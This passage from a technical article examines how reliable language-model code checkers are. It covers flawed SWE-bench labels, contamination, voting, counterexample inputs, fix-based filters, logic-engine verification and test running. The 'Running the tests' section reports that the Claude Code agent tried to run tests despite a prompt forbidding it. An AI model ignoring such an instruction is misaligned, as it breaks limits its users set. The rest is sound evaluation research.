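Wu and colleagues don't combine figures like these into a single rate, because the audits sampled different patches and defined failure differently. But every audit found a substantial number of faulty patches among those that passed. The problem seems smaller for short, self-contained programs with thorough tests. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), which consists mostly of such programs, reports that 1.85% of its passing patches are wrong.

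### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove tasks with unfair tests. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tests still reject correct patches, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

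At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests require a particular implementation. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description doesn't mention that name. A correct patch that uses another name fails before any test can run. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't specify. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three because the original developers fixed all three together.

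OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, have a serious flaw.

Zhang and colleagues checked a whole collection of tasks, SWE-Gym. Two models read each assertion in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing, and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. An agent then wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a fix that at least one of the models considered reasonable. SWE-Gym did not have the human screening that SWE-bench Verified had, which may partly explain the high share.

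One of these tasks is to make the pandas library warn users about an outdated feature. The issue doesn't give the wording of the warning, but the hidden test requires the developers' exact sentence. The test is reasonable for pandas, but it wrongly labels a patch as failing to resolve the issue if the patch words the warning differently.

The errors were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A researcher who picks hard patches to challenge a checker may therefore also be picking bad labels.

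### How wrong labels change a checker's score

A perfect checker would score badly against faulty labels. If 15 of 100 patches that pass the tests are wrong, it would correctly reject those 15, but each rejection would count as a false alarm. A checker that misses the same faults as the tests would get a perfect score.

The 200 patches behind the 93% result came from the coding agent live-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro. Yu and colleagues tested the same combination, and their stronger tests cut its score on SWE-bench Verified from 77.4% to 65.4%. About 60 of the 387 patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones. If the 100 passing patches in Ugare and Chandra's sample are typical, around 15 of them have the wrong label.

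Opus made 14 errors by the original labels, but 15 incorrect patches were labelled correct, so its true accuracy could be between 85.5% and 99.5%. If Opus accepted all 15, the scoring missed those errors and the true total was 29. If all 14 recorded errors were rejections of mislabelled patches, its only real error was accepting the fifteenth. The true accuracy is probably nearer the lower figure, because the form told Opus to ignore inputs that the tests don't use.

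Tests that are too strict distort the score in another way. A pandas patch might give a sensible warning without the exact sentence that the hidden test requires. A checker that reads only the issue should accept this patch, and the scoring would count that as a missed failure. A checker that can also read the test will predict the failure and get credit for rejecting a patch that does what the issue asks. Access to the tests can therefore raise a checker's score without improving its judgement of the code.

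Mislabelled cases usually make a good checker look worse if they are unrelated to its weaknesses, but they make it look better if they coincide with them. Adding more cases of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, which means that a model saw a benchmark's problems or solutions during training. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a separate fault from weak tests. Even a new task can have poor tests, and thorough tests don't prevent models from memorizing an old task's answer.

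OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark, using up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced some fixes or descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5, asked about a fix to the astronomy library Astropy, named the file and method and quoted the removed lines and their comment.

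Opus 4.5 also produced the 93% result. A checker that has memorized the developers' fix has an advantage it won't have on a company's private code. But GPT-5 had the answers and repeatedly prompted the models to recall them, so the recall it elicited doesn't establish that Opus used memorized fixes when it compared patches. OpenAI published examples of recall but didn't report how often it occurred.

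In February, OpenAI recommended moving to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark in which it had found less contamination. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check had found 200 faulty tasks out of 731, and a separate group of engineers had found 249.

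A model can also find the answer during the test. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the repository copies in both SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro contained later commits that included the fix. When another group repaired SWE-bench Pro and blocked such leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. That group also revised 102 tasks, so the leaks may not account for every change.

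The dates of fixes can help detect contamination. Tuzikov's models repaired 10 of 33 defects whose fixes were old enough to be in their training data, and 20 of 66 whose fixes were newer or had never been public, counting each model's attempt separately. Both rates are about 30%, so there is no sign that the models benefited from having seen the fixes in training, although a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

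### A small local trial

A team can avoid most of these problems by testing the checker on its own recent changes. A few days' work is enough to detect whether the checker's accuracy is far below the published figure.

1. Decide what the checker should judge: a written requirement, unchanged behaviour or agreement with a reference. Fix the model version, the prompt and the tools before looking at any results. Decide in advance how to count answers such as UNKNOWN.

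2. Draw a random sample of real changes, for example 100 from the past few months. Picking interesting ones would make the share of faulty changes meaningless. If the code is public, use changes made after the model's training data ends. Remove later commits from the checker's copy of the repository, since a commit titled "revert broken refactoring" gives the answer away.

3. Plant known faults in other changes, because a random sample will probably contain too few real ones to measure the miss rate. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* picks a line, a type of edit and a category of bug at random, has a model make the edit, and keeps the result only if the tests fail. A team without tests can keep a fault only if someone finds an input that exposes it. One-line faults tend to be easy, so the set should also include renames that collide with an existing name and deletions that break another file.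 *Probe to Generate* (2026) suggests a further source: altered versions of a correct patch that still pass the existing tests.

4. Have two people label every real change without seeing the checker's verdict or each other's labels. They should run the code wherever they can, even if the checker won't. They also need the option of "uncertain", because people disagree about patches more than one might expect. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues describe, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118.

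5. Run the checker on the real and planted changes in mixed order. If people re-examine the labels afterwards, they should review some cases where the checker agreed with the label as well as those where it disagreed. Correcting only the disagreements can raise the checker's score but never lower it.

6. Report both error rates as counts with intervals, and keep real and planted faults apart.

Tuzikov's own trial of the *RoboBugBench* grader shows why a checker should be tested on both correct and fake repairs. The grader judges a repair by running the robot in a simulator. It accepted all five correct patches that Tuzikov wrote to test it, which alone would have looked like a perfect result, but it also accepted all 11 fake repairs, which hid the symptom and left the defect in place.

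Results from a trial of this size might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Checker's errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound real changes | 6 of 90 flagged | 7% | 3% to 14% |
| Faulty real changes | 3 of 10 accepted | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| Planted faults | 5 of 50 accepted | 10% | 4% to 21% |

Since 10 of the team's 100 changes were faulty, it should expect about 100 faulty ones in the next 1,000. The checker would miss 30 of them at its miss rate on real faults (3 of 10), or 10 at its miss rate on planted faults (5 of 50). The difference between the two rates could be chance, so the team should plan for 30 misses until it has labelled more real faults.

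## Deciding whether to accept, ask again or run the code

A trial on past changes shows how often a checker is wrong, but not which of its later verdicts will be wrong. A developer with a single verdict can accept it, ask again, ask for evidence, have another program check the reasoning, or run the code. Some of these options take far more time and money than others. Gheyi and colleagues paid $0.79 for GPT-5.4 to judge all 226 of their Java refactorings, about a third of a cent each, and each judgment took about three seconds. Running a project's tests may first require building an environment for it.

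### Asking again

A language model's output is partly random, so the same check can accept a patch on one run and reject it on the next. A developer can run the check several times and take the most common answer.

Oliveira and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B three times on each of their 217 Python diffs. The first run agreed with the expert on 79.3% of the diffs, and the majority verdict of the three runs agreed on 83.9%, a gain of ten diffs. The three runs took nearly nine hours in total on a desktop PC, or about 50 seconds per judgement.

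All three runs agreed on 78% of the diffs. The published rates imply that these unanimous answers were right about 88% of the time, while the majority answer was right about 70% of the time when the runs disagreed. A split vote is therefore a good reason to look at a diff more closely, but unanimous answers also call for some caution because about one in eight was wrong.

GPT-5.4 gained less from repetition on the Java bugs. Taking the majority answer from five runs raised its accuracy from 93.8% to 94.7%, or two more bugs out of 226.

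Voting removes only errors that come and go. Suppose a model has a probability $q$ of misjudging a particular program each time it reads it, and the runs are independent. The majority of three runs is then wrong with probability

$$3q^2 - 2q^3.$$

If $q$ is 0.2, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If $q$ is 0.6, it is wrong about 65% of the time, which is worse than a single run. If $q$ is 1, voting changes nothing.

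GPT-5.4 repeated most of its errors across runs. If every program had carried the same 6.2% risk of error, a majority vote of five runs would have misjudged less than one program in the whole set. The vote misjudged 12, and all five runs were wrong on six of them. One of the six was the NetBeans refactoring that left a method call on a plain number. GPT-5.4 accepted it on the false premise that Java would convert the number into an object. GPT-OSS-20B misjudged roughly 10% of the Python diffs in all three runs, and no voting rule can correct those errors.

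More votes don't necessarily help either. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini whether Python patches contained security fixes. A single answer was right 82.43% of the time, and a majority vote of nine answers was right 82.48% of the time. On C and C++ code that might contain a vulnerability, the figures were 55.23% and 55.12%.

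Asking a different model may give a better second opinion than asking the same one again. On their first runs, GPT-5.4 misclassified 14 of the Java bugs and Claude 4.6 Sonnet misclassified 12, but only two bugs were misclassified by both. In five runs, GPT-5.4 never classified six of the bugs correctly. A developer could therefore treat a change as suspect if either model flags it. This rule produces no false alarms on the main Java set, but only because every refactoring in that set is faulty. On the 50 safe refactorings, GPT-5.4 flagged two and GPT-OSS-20B flagged seven, so combining those two models would produce between seven and nine false alarms.

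Extra checks are also cheaper if a team saves them for doubtful cases. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, tested this on the steps a coding agent takes. A small model scored each step the agent proposed, and the agent produced alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4% of steps. The share of issues solved rose from 75.5% to 77.2%, and the total cost rose by 9%. Comparing alternatives at every step, with an untrained version of the small model, solved 76.4% at more than twice the original cost. The gains are small, and the cost figures leave out running the small model. The experiment tested an agent's next action rather than verdicts on finished code, but a team could apply the same idea by sending only split votes and UNKNOWN answers to a stronger model.

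### Asking for an input that shows the difference

A checker that reports a change in behaviour should be able to name an input on which the two versions differ. For the developer's patch to `average`, it might name the empty list. A short script then settles the matter:

```python
for version in (old_average, new_average):
    try:
        print(version([]))
    except Exception as error:
        print(type(error).__name__)
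```

It prints `ZeroDivisionError` for the old version and `0.0` for the new one. This check runs code, but it needs much less than a test suite. If the function depends on nothing else in the project, the developer can paste both versions into an empty file and run them.

The test that Gheyi and colleagues required with each reported behaviour change served this purpose. It had to compile unmodified with both versions of the code, and the model got credit only if the test passed on one and failed on the other. For the Eclipse bug in which `super` came to mean a different class, GPT-5.4's test asserted only that calling `m` on a `C` object returns 10.

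When the models reported a behaviour change, they usually supplied a test that exposed it. Over five runs on the 41 real behaviour changes, GPT-5.4 reported a change 191 times and supplied 185 working tests, while GPT-OSS-20B reported a change 197 times and supplied 182. The other tests didn't compile or gave the same result on both versions. Every refactoring in this group changed behaviour, so the warnings with broken tests were also correct. When a test doesn't expose a difference, that is a reason to ask the model for another input rather than dismiss the warning.

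A successful demonstration also needs checking, because it may use an input that no caller would supply. GPT-5.4's two false alarms on safe refactorings came from reflection-based tests with a similar flaw. If a checker rejects a change to `average` because the new version treats `None` differently, the developer still has to decide whether any caller passes `None`.

The script that compares the results can also be wrong. Miceli Barone and colleagues trained models on a game in which one model writes a variant of a short Python program and another has to find an input on which the two programs behave differently. A script runs both programs to check the answer. An early version of this script checked whether the two results were the same object in memory, when it should have compared their values. In Python, two separate lists with the same contents are equal but are not the same object,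 so the script could report a difference where there was none. It also accepted some inputs that the original program couldn't handle. As a result, some of the training examples contained no real difference. Anyone writing such a script should first decide which inputs count and how to compare results, the $D$ and $O$ in the definition of equivalence.

Even an older model can usually find an input on which two short programs behave differently. GPT-4o-mini found one for 88.4% of the variants made from held-out exercises before it was trained on the task, and for 91.7% afterward. All the pairs differed, so these rates don't measure how often a model would wrongly report a difference between two equivalent programs.

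Asking the checker for an input mainly reduces false alarms. Running that input can confirm a rejection, but an acceptance comes with no input to run. After an acceptance, asking the checker for the input most likely to cause trouble and running the code on it may catch a few missed changes, but none of these studies measured how many.

### Testing the model's own fix

When a checker rejects code, it can often propose a correction. Jin and Chen used the correction as evidence of whether the rejection was right. If the original code was already correct, the changed version should behave the same or worse.

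Suppose a model rejects the maintainers' version of `average` on the grounds that it fails for a list with one score, and proposes a fix that returns `scores[0]` in that case. For `[70]`, the original returns 70.0 and the fixed version returns 70, which are equal. If the two versions also agree on the other inputs and both pass the tests, neither the fix nor the rejection was necessary.

Their filter acts only when the model answers NO and supplies a fix. It runs the original code and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement.

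| Original code | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to YES |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to YES, because the fix broke working code |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the NO |
| Fails | Fails | Drops the extra tests and asks the model again, up to twice, showing it the failed tests. Keeps the NO if that settles nothing |

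The next table shows the effect on HumanEval, in percent, with the prompt that asks for an explanation and a fix.

| Model | Correct rejected: before | after | Buggy accepted: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 23.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.0 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 | 27.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small | 50.0 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

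Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. On MBPP they fell from 69.0% to 28.9% and on QuixBugs from 51.0% to 24.0%. Most models accepted a few more buggy programs, because some of those programs pass the tests. Gemini accepted fewer on HumanEval, probably because it answered differently on another run. The filter can't have caused that drop, since it never turns a YES into a NO.

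These results are weak evidence about projects without tests, because the filter had access to the benchmark's tests. A developer with good tests could run them and skip the checker. The correct HumanEval programs are the benchmark's own solutions, so nearly all of them should have passed its tests. GPT-4o with the filter still rejected almost a quarter of them, possibly because some of the generated tests were wrong.

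A developer without a test suite could still use one part of the method, comparing the original code with the fix. This comparison requires inputs but no expected outputs, and a model can supply the inputs. If both versions produce the same output for every input, the developer can ask the model which input its fix was meant to handle. Jin and Chen didn't report results for this part alone.

### Checking the reasoning

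If the code can't run, a program can still check whether a model's conclusion follows from its statements about the code. Sistla and Balakrishnan built a three-stage system that does this for questions about whether two pieces of code are equivalent.

1. **Analysis.** An agent searches the codebase, collects the code it considers relevant, and gives a verdict with an explanation.
2. **Translation.** A second model call restates the collected code as a list of facts in a fixed vocabulary. The facts record where each variable gets its value, which operation produces it and which conditions it depends on. Other facts pair up the variables of the two versions and name the ones whose final values matter.
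3. **Verification.** Soufflé, a logic engine for program analysis, applies fixed rules to the facts. The two versions are equivalent if every variable that matters in one has an equivalent partner in the other when the code finishes.

Take the change that replaces `sum(scores) / len(scores)` with NumPy's `mean`. In simplified form, the facts about the last operation might be:

```
binaryFun("/", "total", "count", 2)     # old version, line 2
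unaryFun("np.mean", "scores", 2)        # new version, line 2
```

The rules treat two results as equivalent only if the same operation produced them from equivalent inputs. Division and `np.mean` are different operations, so Soufflé would report that the versions are not equivalent. If a model had predicted from the name `mean` that nothing changed, this result would contradict its prediction.

In one of the real examples, C code reserves memory for a cache. The original stores the cache's size only after the memory request succeeds, while the new version stores it beforehand, so the stored values differ if the request fails. The agent assumed that the calling code would handle this and declared the versions equivalent. In the translated facts, only one of the two assignments depended on the request succeeding, so Soufflé reported a difference.

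The researchers tried 20 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

| Agent's verdict | Soufflé's result | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 9 |
| Wrong | Disagrees, so it catches the error | 6 |
| Wrong | Agrees, so it misses the error | 2 |
| Right | Disagrees, so it overturns a correct verdict | 3 |

In all six caught errors, the agent had labeled two different programs equivalent, which is the kind of error that lets a faulty change through. Much of this success comes from how often Soufflé returned "not equivalent". It did so for 17 of the 20 pairs, although only 12 differed. Always returning "not equivalent" would have caught the same six errors but could never confirm an equivalence, whereas Soufflé confirmed three, all correctly. One of the correct verdicts it overturned was on a `switch` statement rewritten as a chain of `if` and `else`, because the vocabulary couldn't express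 that the two forms match.

The sample can't give an error rate because it has only 20 pairs, and the researchers picked 15 of them so that the vocabulary would be sufficient. For a verdict to be sound, the facts must be true of the code and the verdict must follow from the facts. Soufflé checks only that the verdict follows, so if the translating model leaves out a line or misstates a condition, the verdict can rest on a false description of the code.

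Repeated attempts help more in translation than in voting, because each attempt can add facts that an earlier one left out. In a separate experiment on 20 memory bugs, the agent explained the cause correctly in 88 of 100 runs. The logic engine confirmed 18 of those explanations from a single translation and 36 from five combined, which is still less than half. It confirmed no wrong explanations.

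Many questions don't fit this approach. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) gives two examples: whether an external parser is safe, and whether a newly disclosed vulnerability affects the version in use. For most teams, the compiler is a more practical formal check. It tests fewer properties, but it works from the code itself.

### Running the tests

In a recent experiment on program repair, running code seemed to add little. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 200 issues, the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set from the same benchmark family. In one setting, the agents could run anything. In another, the prompt forbade them to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies weren't installed. A patch counted as solving its issue if it passed the official tests.

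| Agent and model | Issues | Solved without running tests | Solved with free use of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| | Verified | 13% | 14% |

For Claude Code, the ban cut the text the model processed by 56% to 62% and the time by about half. Codex saved much less, and almost nothing on the Verified issues.

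Claude Code didn't fully obey the ban. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and about half of those attempts gave a usable result. When Lin and colleagues blocked the commands on the Verified issues, it solved 63%, compared with 67% when it was allowed to run tests. None of the differences is statistically significant, but with 100 issues each, the comparisons could miss a real difference of several points. Only one of the six was precise enough to show that the two settings differed by less than five points.

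Part of the explanation is that the two commercial agents often managed without feedback. In over half of their attempts they edited the code only once, and on the issues they solved they nearly always changed the right file, with or without test runs. The tests they chose to run were also unreliable for checking their patches. Lin and colleagues looked at issues that an agent failed to solve whether or not it was allowed to run tests, and on which it had tested its patch when allowed. At least one test run passed on 81% of these issues for Claude Code and on all of them for Codex. These percentages are approximate because the paper's totals for these issues are inconsistent.

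The experiment therefore shows that agents can write about as many correct patches without running tests as with them, but not that they can tell which of their patches are correct. Claude Code solved 63% of the Lite issues without test runs, and Lin and colleagues identified the solved ones by running the official tests. A developer deciding whether to accept one of those patches still has to find out whether it is correct.

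It also provides little evidence about the value of running a project's established tests on a finished patch, because the agents chose what to run and when, often using scripts they had just written. An agent's report that its own tests pass is weak evidence that a patch is correct. Passing a test suite that other people wrote and that runs the changed lines is stronger evidence, although wrong patches can pass that too.

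### Choosing a step

Whether it is worth running the code after a checker accepts a change depends on what a fault would cost. Let $w$ be the share of accepted changes that are wrong, $d$ the share of those faults that running the code would expose, $L$ the hours lost if a fault reaches users, and $E$ the hours it takes to run the code. Running it pays off when

$$w \, d \, L > E.$$

Suppose 2% of accepted changes are wrong, as in the first of the two projects used to illustrate error rates. If running the code would expose half the faults and each fault wastes 40 hours, a run saves 24 minutes on average. That justifies running a ten-minute test suite. An environment that takes eight hours to set up saves more time than it takes only if it serves more than 20 such changes. In the second project, where 7.3% of accepted changes are wrong, six changes would be enough.

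The table below turns the evidence into rules for a single verdict. Nobody has tested these rules as a set. "Partly" in the third column means that the changed function runs on its own but the project doesn't. In a compiled language, the developer should compile the code first whenever possible.

| Cost of a missed change | Has the checker seen the callers and other code that matters? | Can the code run? | If the checker accepts | If the checker rejects |
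|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No, or partly | Accept the change | Ask for an input that shows the difference, then run it or trace it by hand |
| Low | No | No, or partly | Let the checker search the repository and ask again | Look for a real caller that the change would break |
| Low | Either | Yes, with tests that reach the changed lines | Run the tests | Run the tests and the checker's input |
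| High | Yes | Partly | Ask a different model, then run both versions on edge cases | Run the checker's input on both versions |
| High | No | Partly | Let the checker search the repository, then run both versions on edge cases | Run the checker's input and confirm that a real caller could supply it |
| High | Either | No | Have a person review the change, or build an environment | Have a person examine the difference that the checker cites |
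| High | Either | Yes, with tests that reach the changed lines | Run the tests, then both versions on edge cases | Run the tests and the checker's input, and hold the change until someone explains the objection |
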